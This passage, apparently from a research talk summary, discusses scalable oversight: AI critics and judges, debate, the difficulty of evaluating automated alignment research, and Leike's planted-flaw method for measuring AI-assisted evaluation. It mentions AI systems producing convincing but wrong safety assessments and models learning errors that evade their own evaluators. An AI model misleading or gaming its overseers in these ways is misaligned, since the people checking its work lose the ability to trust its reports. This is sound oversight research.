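So far, results vary with the task and the judge. Critics helped AI judges with programs and logic puzzles, where a judge could test an objection. In *Confirmation Bias*, experts could verify the answers to legal and surgical questions, but non-experts did no better after 20 minutes of research than by trusting the model. Alignment research may be harder still to judge. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that it includes many tasks with no clear criteria, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. AI systems doing this research could then produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments without intending sabotage. A post with the same title adds that debate may not solve this, because it has no good method for combining correlated evidence.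 For example, ten studies that share one faulty dataset may deserve little more weight than one.

Leike proposes a way to measure progress without knowing the perfect answer. Researchers take a real answer from a model, plant a subtle flaw in some copies, and show each evaluator either the original or a flawed copy. They compare how often evaluators find the flaw with and without AI assistance. In an earlier experiment with summaries, AI-written critiques helped people find more flaws. An audience member objected that evaluators might detect signs of tampering instead of the flaw. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than the errors a model makes after training against the same evaluators.
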